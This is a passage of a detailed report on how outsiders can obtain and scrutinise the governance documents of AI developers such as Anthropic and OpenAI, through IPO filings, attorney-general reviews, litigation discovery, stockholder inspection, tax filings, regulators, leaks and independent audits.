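SEC rules also require the prospectus to include a table of the shares held by directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces the founders' entries from an amended prospectus. Each of the seven founders held between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares on 30 September, counting certain stock options, for a total of about 1.7 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, however, an investor could own shares worth tens of billions of dollars and still be below the 5% threshold.

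Readers also learned that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

According to the prospectus cover, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which retells another outlet's report, describes a limit that may explain the word "generally". The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Before the listing, summaries of the Trust's power gave it four of the seven seats without qualification.

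### What changed between the drafts

EDGAR, the SEC's free online database, now holds seven versions of Anthropic's registration statement, from the first confidential draft to the public filing. A deal lawyer compared them within two days for The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

The first draft contained no special share for the founders and left control with the Trust. A later draft added the Class F share, which carried 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, shows that Reuters had seen a draft with the share by late September, so Anthropic must have added it during the preceding four months.

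The most important result of the comparison is that Anthropic introduced a second centre of power in a document the public could not read. Since 2023, it had explained its unusual governance mainly by describing the Trust. Outsiders first heard about the second centre of power through leaks to the press, and when Anthropic published the drafts, the founders' share was already part of a finished offer.

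The drafts do not show who proposed the share or why. The founders may have wanted to protect the company's mission from new stockholders, who can buy voting shares on the open market. They may also have wanted a counterweight to the Trust. The text would have been the same in either case, so only minutes, correspondence or testimony could show what the founders intended.

Other edits made the company's claims more modest. Anthropic cut the claim that it had seen "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". It also replaced a revenue-per-employee figure projected from recent sales with one based on past revenue. The Legal 500's lawyer attributes these changes to the SEC's staff, having seen similar comments on many other companies' filings. That is a reasonable guess, which outsiders can check once the SEC publishes its comment letters and the company's replies. The SEC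 does this no sooner than 20 business days after it declares a statement effective, which suggests mid-December at the earliest for Anthropic. The letters should also show whether the staff asked about the Trust or the founders' share.

Anyone can repeat the exercise with the method that works for certificates. The sections to compare are "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals", "Description of Capital Stock" and the risk factors on governance. Where a summary in the prospectus differs from an exhibit, the exhibit is more reliable because it contains the binding terms.

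### What happens if the filing is wrong

A company risks more by misdescribing its governance in a registration statement than in a blog post. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to check the text.

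After the listing, investors usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers a wider range of false statements but requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The SEC can bring its own cases, and a wilful lie in a registration statement is a crime.

Securities law protects the public less than it protects people who buy shares. Suppose that Northlake AI, the invented company whose founders could secretly dissolve its safety trust, listed its shares and described the trust in its prospectus but left out the power to dissolve it. The omission would probably be material. But if the founders then dissolved the trust and released a risky model, and the share price doubled, buyers would have no loss to recover, and the people the trust was meant to protect would have no claim under section 11. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over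 vague statements, such as a commitment to responsible development, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI appears not to have published a registration statement by late October 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would publish one before Anthropic priced its shares, but Parekh (2026), in the 28 October newsletter *AI*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

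It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has submitted a confidential draft. Parekh writes that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic had all filed by June. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had filed ahead of OpenAI, which is compatible with Parekh's account only if OpenAI filed soon afterwards. Outsiders cannot check this on EDGAR, because a confidential draft does not appear there until the company publishes it. One person interviewed by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement when faced with a poor valuation. If that happened during a confidential review, the public might at first see only the revised terms, although the earlier drafts would be released later.

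SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, listed in June and raised about $86 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. Item 601 requires a parent company to file its own charter and bylaws and a list of its significant subsidiaries, but not each subsidiary's internal rules. SpaceX could therefore comply without publishing any document about how xAI decides whether to release a model. Its filing has not yet been checked for voluntary disclosures about xAI.

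Google has been listed since 2004, but the public learned about DeepMind's ethics agreement from a magazine. DeepMind was a small purchase for Google, so the terms of the deal could be immaterial to Google's stockholders even if they were very important for the future of AI.

### Disclosure written for investors

In a prospectus, a company warns buyers about anything that could lower the value of their shares. Anthropic cautions in its filing that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports a similar warning that the company might delay or abandon business opportunities to serve its public benefit purpose.

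Critics of the Trust worry about the opposite, that it will be too weak to cost stockholders anything. Section 11 gives a company good reason to warn investors about a strong trust, but much less reason to disclose that the trust might be weak. Statements in the risk factors about what the Trust might do are therefore poor evidence that it could or would do it. The exhibits are better evidence, because the company cannot make a clause stronger by describing it cautiously.

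The filing contains even less about how Anthropic makes decisions on safety. The risk factors run to almost 100 pages and include a statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Zvi, who read the filing closely, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and seemed to play down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic gave examples of restraint, such as limiting access to its Mythos Preview model and deciding not to build image and video generators. It selected the examples itself, and they do not show whether the board or the trustees took part in these decisions, what objections anyone raised or which requests for caution management refused. Securities rules do not generally require a company to publish board minutes, committee papers or the risk assessments behind a release.

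Investors who dislike the structure can decline to buy the shares, but neither they nor the public can negotiate it. A company that can raise enough money privately may never have to file.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, a separate document, comes closer to what these outsiders want. Anthropic (2026) promises a new one each year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The first one assesses the company's progress towards its charter and ends with commentary from the Trust. But Anthropic chose the measures of success, and since the report is not part of the registration statement, a misleading passage in it would not by itself expose the company to a claim under section 11.

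## Obtaining documents without the company's consent

A privately held company may still have to hand over its governance documents. Attorneys general, courts, stockholders and regulators can all demand documents, and employees sometimes leak them. Most outsiders have none of these powers, so they need to know who has them and how much the public sees afterwards.

| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Usual time | What the public sees |
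|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | A state's chief lawyer, for charities | Almost anything relevant to the review | About a year for OpenAI | What the office publishes |
| Lawsuit | A person or company with a legal claim | Papers relevant to the claim; sworn testimony | A year or more | Filings and exhibits that the judge does not seal |
| Section 220 | Stockholders | Minutes, board papers and a short list of other records | Weeks, or months if the company refuses | Usually nothing, unless a lawsuit follows |
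| Section 218 | Stockholders and the trust's beneficiaries | Voting trust agreements | Any business day | Nothing directly |
| Tax filings | Anyone | A nonprofit's returns and its application for tax exemption | Up to 30 days | Nearly everything |
| Regulators and Congress | Agencies and committees | Whatever their legal powers cover | Months or years | A report, a hearing or nothing |
| Insiders | Anyone whom an insider trusts | Whatever the insider can reach | Unpredictable | What the source and publisher release |

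### The attorneys general and OpenAI

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors, so US states give that job to their attorneys general, who act for the people the charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California has a similar power over out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there.

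Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. That plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and in 2025 OpenAI instead proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Jennings's office hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reported that the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025 about the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They warned that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it.

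OpenAI and Bonta's office agreed to a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is six pages long. Bonta based his position on a much larger set of papers from OpenAI and its advisers, which the memorandum calls "the Information" but does not list or attach. Outsiders did learn several clauses of the new company's certificate of incorporation, one phrase from the safety committee's mandate, and the existence of two private contracts between the nonprofit and the company. One contract covers the committee's approval rights, and the other covers the staff and resources that the company must provide.

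The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gets its power over directors from its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, its board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the commercial company's directors, and can also remove them. That board also decides whether the foundation gives up the shares. Jennings's Delaware announcement described these powers without mentioning that they depend on the shares, so someone who read only that announcement would not have known that the foundation's board could end the foundation's control.

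The memorandum uses the word "sole" for the power to appoint directors but not for the power to remove them, which leaves open whether other stockholders can remove them too. Another clause requires the foundation's approval to create shares that vote on the election of directors, but exempts certain issues of Class B shares. The exemption would be unnecessary if Class B shares could never carry such a vote. An outsider can check both points by ordering the company's full certificate from Delaware.

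The foundation must also approve a sale of the company's material assets, a change to its mission and any amendment that singles out the Class N shares for worse treatment. Bonta's office gets 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or to a material cut in the Class N rights. The office can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense, but it has no veto under the memorandum.

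The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. He can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require "mitigation measures", including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's risk thresholds. A contract must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

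How much all this restrains the company depends on what counts as "safety and security". Bonta's office can check this in the contract, which OpenAI had to send it, but the public cannot. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had published neither the contractual language nor the foundation board's written consent of September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI must notify Bonta's office before any material change to that authority, and Jennings's office before significant changes in corporate governance, but neither state's published terms require it to tell the public in advance.

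Two outside observers disagreed about the result. Robert Bartlett, who teaches law and business at Stanford, saw a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Both could be right, since Bartlett was describing the committee's powers and Weissman was describing the nonprofit's record. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally asked to delay two models.

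The two states also worded one of their conditions differently. Jennings gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the foundation's board and, Stokel-Walker reports, made him only a non-voting observer at the company. That satisfies Delaware's wording. But Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, so whether he satisfies California's depends on what "current" means. Bonta's office may well accept the appointment, since it achieves the clause's purpose.

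Neither attorney general audited what OpenAI told them. Bonta's office wrote that it was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had provided, and made its decision conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. An outsider who finds a document contradicting OpenAI's representations can therefore send it to an office with the power to act on it. Anyone can also request records under California's Public Records Act, although the office is likely to refuse under the exemption for the attorney general's investigations.

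Anthropic began as a for-profit company, so no attorney general had a comparable reason to read its Trust Agreement.

### What Musk v. OpenAI brought out

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This stage, called discovery, is open only to people with a legal claim. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, argued in his lawsuit that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a commercial business. OpenAI replied that a donor had no right to enforce such a trust.

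Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that defence in January 2026, in a ruling that FindLaw publishes as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She relied partly on an earlier Californian case, in which a donor sued over a medical professorship it had funded at UCLA. Under her reading, people other than an attorney general can enforce a charity's promises, but members of the public who have never given it money would still struggle to bring a case.

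Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped that case and filed another in federal court in August. According to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), the court unsealed thousands of pages in January 2026, including parts of depositions (sworn interviews before trial) of Sam Altman, other executives and former directors. Outsiders can download unsealed filings from PACER, the federal courts' paid database, and often find free copies elsewhere.

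The judge's order contains several facts that would have changed an outsider's view of the nonprofit's control. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that investors would receive a "capped return". An OpenAI representative testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and that investors had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in what was left. The nonprofit kept formal control of the for-profit arm, but OpenAI had moved all of the nonprofit's employees and substantially all of its intellectual property there.

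In February 2022, more than two years before the news that prompted Jennings's review, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One objective was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the risk of breaking the rule that a charity must not serve private interests. Nobody could have learned of the plan from the nonprofit's governing documents, because they had not yet been changed.

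Musk's lawyers also obtained private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November 2017, after he and Altman assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the notes and argues that they read very differently in context. Both sides chose their extracts to win a case, so a reader should look for the complete entry before relying on either version.

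Testimony about Altman's dismissal in 2023 helps explain how a board with full legal power could still be weak. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, a co-founder and director, testified that the independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots to support a memo about Altman. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, said in a video deposition that the nonprofit structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but relied on him for much of what they knew. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings and receive its papers partly addresses this problem.

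The expert witnesses were less helpful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that if Musk's lawyers could prove their facts, OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice. Two other law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, saw no problem with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported, so documents about particular safety decisions mattered only if they related to the charitable mission.

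On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, so OpenAI won without a ruling that its conduct was proper.

Musk announced that he would appeal, but he first needed a final judgment because antitrust claims in the same case were still open. He asked for one on 19 May. The judge had not granted it, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, as of the latest available account, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary from August or later. In July, the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. A settlement would end the supply of new documents from the case.

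A judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce depositions from the Musk case in copyright lawsuits against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). Two of Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in a Texas antitrust case due before a jury in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple, the other defendant, settled in September on undisclosed terms. The Texas case is about competition between chatbots, so governance documents may play little part in it.

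### Stockholders' right to inspect

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records for a "proper purpose", which must relate to their interests as stockholders. Investigating mismanagement qualifies if the stockholder can show a credible basis for suspecting it, but general curiosity about AI safety does not. The stockholder must first send the company a sworn written demand. If the company refuses, or fails to reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

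Three people died in 2015 after a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream manufacturer. A stockholder used section 220 to get the board's records, which contained no sign that the directors had regularly discussed food safety or had a committee responsible for it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let his lawsuit against the directors proceed. A stockholder in an AI company could look for the same kind of gap in the board's minutes, for instance after a serious incident with a model.

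Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025. Judges had sometimes ordered companies to produce emails when formal records were inadequate. The amended law confines most requests to a list of records:

- the certificate of incorporation and bylaws;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials that directors received for their decisions;
- minutes of stockholder meetings and general communications to stockholders, for the past three years;
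- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence;
- contracts under section 122(18), in which a company gives stockholders a say over its decisions.

Anyone who wants another record must show a compelling need for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is necessary and essential. The demand must describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity". The company can redact unrelated passages and insist on confidentiality.

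Minutes and committee papers are still on the list, so an outsider checking an oversight body loses less from this change than critics of the new law might suggest. Informal records, such as a message in which an executive urges a committee's chair to hurry, have become harder to get. The last item on the list, contracts under section 122(18), could even help outsiders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stockholder, so its contracts with the company might fall under that section, although no court appears to have decided the point.

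Until November 2026, only Anthropic's existing stockholders could try to get its records this way. Now anyone can buy a share, but a recent buyer may have trouble getting records about events before the purchase. A stockholder who gets the documents usually has to keep them confidential. The public sees them only if the stockholder then sues and quotes them in an unsealed complaint.

### Whether a trust like Anthropic's counts as a voting trust

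Section 218 makes voting trust agreements easier to inspect. The company must receive a copy of the agreement, and any stockholder or beneficiary of the trust may read it during business hours without giving a reason. If the rule applied to Anthropic's Trust, any employee who held one share could have read the Trust Agreement years before the company filed it with its registration statement.

Section 218 arguably did apply, because Anthropic's trustees hold voting power with no financial stake, as trustees usually do under a voting trust, and the section covers newly issued shares as well as old ones. But it describes stockholders who deposit shares under an agreement, whereas Anthropic issued its Class T shares directly to the Trust.

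*Lehrman v. Cohen*, a Delaware Supreme Court case from 1966, makes the argument difficult to win. Two families each controlled half the board of Giant Food, a supermarket chain. To prevent deadlock, the company created one share that could elect a fifth director but had almost no financial value, and issued it to the company's lawyer. One side later argued that this was an illegal voting trust. The court disagreed because the families had kept the votes attached to their own shares, even though those votes now counted for less.

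Anthropic's arrangement is very similar, so section 218 probably does not apply to it. The result would be different at Northlake AI, the invented company with a weak safety trust, if its founders had transferred their existing shares to the trustees. A company's lawyers can therefore prevent ordinary stockholders from inspecting a trust agreement by creating a new share for the trust. The inspection rule does not cover voting agreements either.

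### Tax filings

Anyone can ask a US charity for its three most recent tax returns and its original application for tax exemption. The charity has 30 days to answer a written request. The application normally includes the founding charter and any bylaws that existed at the time, so outsiders can get some of OpenAI's early governance documents even though OpenAI has decided to release only what the law requires.

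Omissions from these filings can also be useful. Microsoft, a co-defendant in the Musk case, pointed out that OpenAI's 2016 application disclosed no agreement with Musk. The omission was evidence, though not proof, that no agreement existed, and it dated from long before OpenAI had a lawsuit to defend.

An organisation must describe any significant changes to its governing documents in its annual return. With extensions, the return for a calendar year can be filed as late as the middle of the following November, so the return covering OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was not due until more than a year later. It should describe changes to the foundation's own rules, but will probably contain only basic information about the company the foundation controls.

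### Regulators and Congress

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and reports on their models. The framework must explain who in the company is responsible for managing these risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and fine companies that supply misleading information.

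The AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential. EU residents can request documents from the Commission, which may refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, written to meet the EU code and a California law on safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. Outsiders cannot tell from the published text whether the AI Office has received something more detailed.

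The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has read the kind of contracts that outsiders want. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published a report that described the investors' consultation and control rights but left out the contracts. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Most of what companies hand over in such an investigation is confidential by law, so the public may learn nothing until the agency publishes a report or brings a case.

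Congress is freer to publish, because a committee can subpoena documents and release them over a company's objections. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September 2026 into a breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform, by OpenAI's agents. But a company does not have to answer a senator's questions unless a committee backs them with a subpoena. Committee members also decide what to release, and they may choose passages that suit a hearing over the amendment clauses a lawyer would want to read.

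### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing, said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

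Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later, Piper published documents for the company that managed employees' equity. They gave OpenAI broad power to cancel the equity or block its sale, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. His signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the clauses, but it makes his claim that he had not known harder to accept. The documents also show that the threat was part of the company's formal governance, not just a badly written personnel form.

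OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise it unless it had made the same promise to them. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

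These agreements mattered even to outsiders with no interest in employees' pay, because while the agreements were in force, a lack of complaints from former staff was almost no evidence that OpenAI was well run.

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which collects the exit agreements and other material on OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. Most of the material comes from press reports, court papers and the company's own statements. The collection makes it easier to see how OpenAI's promises changed, but it does not independently confirm the material. If several entries rely on the same article, they are one piece of evidence, so it is worth checking each entry's source. Both groups opposed the restructuring that OpenAI was then seeking, which may have influenced what they selected.

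### What the law now protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

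An employee who finds a weak override clause in a trust agreement would have difficulty using SB 53, because the clause may be legal and create no specific danger. A misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could, however, violate the law. SB 53 does not specifically protect disclosures to journalists, and a lawyer or accountant who handles the trust's papers might not be among the employees it covers.

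SEC rules forbid anyone, including a private company, from obstructing people who want to report a possible securities violation to the agency. Employees of listed companies have extra protection against retaliation when they report suspected fraud on stockholders. An Anthropic employee who believed that the prospectus misdescribed the Trust would therefore be much better protected in reporting it now than before the company's listing.

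EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In limited circumstances they protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities and serious dangers, even where no law has been broken.

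### Checking a leaked document

A genuine leaked contract can still mislead, because it may be a draft, an expired version or an agreement without its latest amendment. Public records can help verify it. If the certificate of incorporation defines "Founders" by reference to a Voting Agreement, the leaked Voting Agreement should contain that definition. Names, dates and share classes should match official filings, and signatories should have held the stated jobs when they signed. A second copy from an unconnected source helps more than confirmation from someone who has seen the same copy.

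Journalists normally ask the company to comment before they publish. They can ask specific questions, such as whether the document is still in force and whether it has been amended. A company that calls a document "outdated" has nearly admitted that it was once real, and journalists can reasonably ask for the current text.

Selective leaking is harder to detect than forgery because every page may be authentic. An employee in a dispute with management may leave out a clause that protects the trustees, while an executive may leak only that clause. Page numbers, lists of schedules and terms the extract uses but never defines can reveal missing parts. Until those parts turn up, an outsider can report what the leaked text provides but should not claim to know how the whole agreement works.

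The source usually takes a much greater legal risk than the publisher. US courts give considerable protection to journalists who publish truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern, even if someone else broke the law to get it. That does not protect an employee who leaks documents from being fired or sued over confidentiality or trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to people who give them to the press.

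A researcher who encourages an employee to copy files can lose some of the legal protection publishers have and put the employee in more danger. Companies can also trace leaks through access logs, hidden marks or small differences in wording between copies, so publishing a scan may identify the source even when the article does not. An employee is safer seeing an independent lawyer before copying anything, and sometimes telling a regulator which document to demand will be enough.

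## Giving an independent auditor confidential access

A company that will not publish a document can still let one outsider read it in confidence and report on it, as Zach Stein-Perlman suggested for Anthropic's Trust Agreement. Anthropic has since filed that agreement, but other important documents are still private, such as the contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee its approval right. The public has to trust the outsider's judgement, and needs to know who chose the outsider, what the outsider saw and what the company could cut from the report.

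In an audit, an independent party examines something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Much of what companies call an audit or an independent review lacks at least one of these elements.

### How an engagement runs

Suppose Northlake AI, the fictional company whose founders can dissolve its safety trust, invites an auditor to check its claim that an independent trust can appoint most of its board.

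Someone must choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Northlake's chief executive could do both, the trustees could choose while the company pays, or a regulator or insurer could do both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed proposal for audits of leading AI developers, would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and ban fees that depend on the result. They don't think this is enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Northlake's usual law firm would be an especially poor choice, since it would be checking its own drafting. Readers can judge the auditor's independence only if the report states the fee, who hired the auditor and what other work the auditor's firm does for the company.

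The two sides then agree on the criteria. An auditor can test a specific question, such as "Can anyone dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent, and by what vote?", but not one as vague as "Is Northlake's governance sound?" If Northlake writes the criteria alone, the auditor may only confirm something that nobody doubted, such as that the trust legally exists. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own tests, write them down before seeing the results, and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. A favourable conclusion is suspect if it comes with no criteria, or with criteria that closely follow the company's press release.

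For Northlake, the auditor needs documents including the certificate, the trust agreement, the voting agreement and the list of shareholdings. The auditor should also ask for a list of every other contract that affects the trust, with a signed statement that the list is complete. The auditor can then ask each of the trustees, directors and company lawyers whether they know of a document missing from the list. Financial auditors may qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals. When an auditor handles this stage poorly, the report often contains a phrase such as "based on documents provided by management", with no list of the documents.

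Confidentiality terms can be strict without doing much harm. The auditor might have to read the papers at Northlake's offices, on a company laptop, without making copies. The terms on what the auditor may say afterwards matter more. Northlake could reasonably be allowed to remove commercial and personal details, but a right to approve the report would let it remove the conclusion. The contract should also let the auditor announce that it has withdrawn, because otherwise an auditor who resigned in protest could not tell the public. If a published report does not describe the company's editing rights, readers cannot rule out that it had a veto.

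Northlake's auditor would test the documents as well as read them. The auditor would work out from the contracts and shareholdings who has enough votes to dissolve the trust, and ask for evidence that the trust elected the directors the company says it elected. If a report only paraphrases clauses, the engagement probably didn't include testing.

Northlake should then see a draft and have a chance to correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, publishing them with the auditor's answers. Companies may also fix problems at this stage, which is useful but can make the final report misleading if it leaves those problems out. If Northlake raised the threshold for dissolving the trust a week before publication, the auditor should still report that the trust had been easy to dissolve until then.

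The auditor should answer the agreed question, state how much confidence the evidence supports, and list any exclusions and reservations. The conclusion should also be dated and state the conditions under which it holds, because a new shareholder agreement could make it wrong the next day. An auditor who read two documents could honestly conclude that "nothing came to our attention", but the public would learn very little from this about the documents the auditor did not read.

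Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the company's word.

### How much confidence an audit can support

Auditors in other industries commonly distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

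| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access to the organisation | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements from the company, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Records of governance decisions, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
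| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams with full access; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several of its many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing. That is a reason to be careful with the paper's optimism about how soon the higher levels will be available, though it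 doesn't invalidate the levels themselves.

The levels cover whole companies and focus largely on AI models, so they need some adaptation for governance documents. A review of summaries can support AAL-1 at most. An auditor given a four-page summary and an interview with Northlake's general counsel could confirm that the company's account was consistent with the public certificate, but could not say how hard it was to dissolve the trust. AAL-2 requires the original contracts, records of decisions and interviews with people in different positions. At that level the auditor should find that the founders control enough votes to dissolve the trust, but might still miss a secret side letter between the founders and an investor.

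Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is correct about the part examined but misleading about the company. They mostly have models in mind, as when an auditor tests a well-protected public chatbot but not a riskier internal version. Someone who studied Northlake's certificate but missed its voting agreement would make the same error.

Documents are in one respect easier to audit than models. An auditor can determine fairly conclusively from the complete text of an amendment clause what vote it requires, whereas even thousands of tests may not show how a model will behave in a new situation. The auditor still has to establish that the text is current, that no other contract changes its effect, and that people follow it.

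### Linklaters, WilmerHale and DeepMind's reviewers

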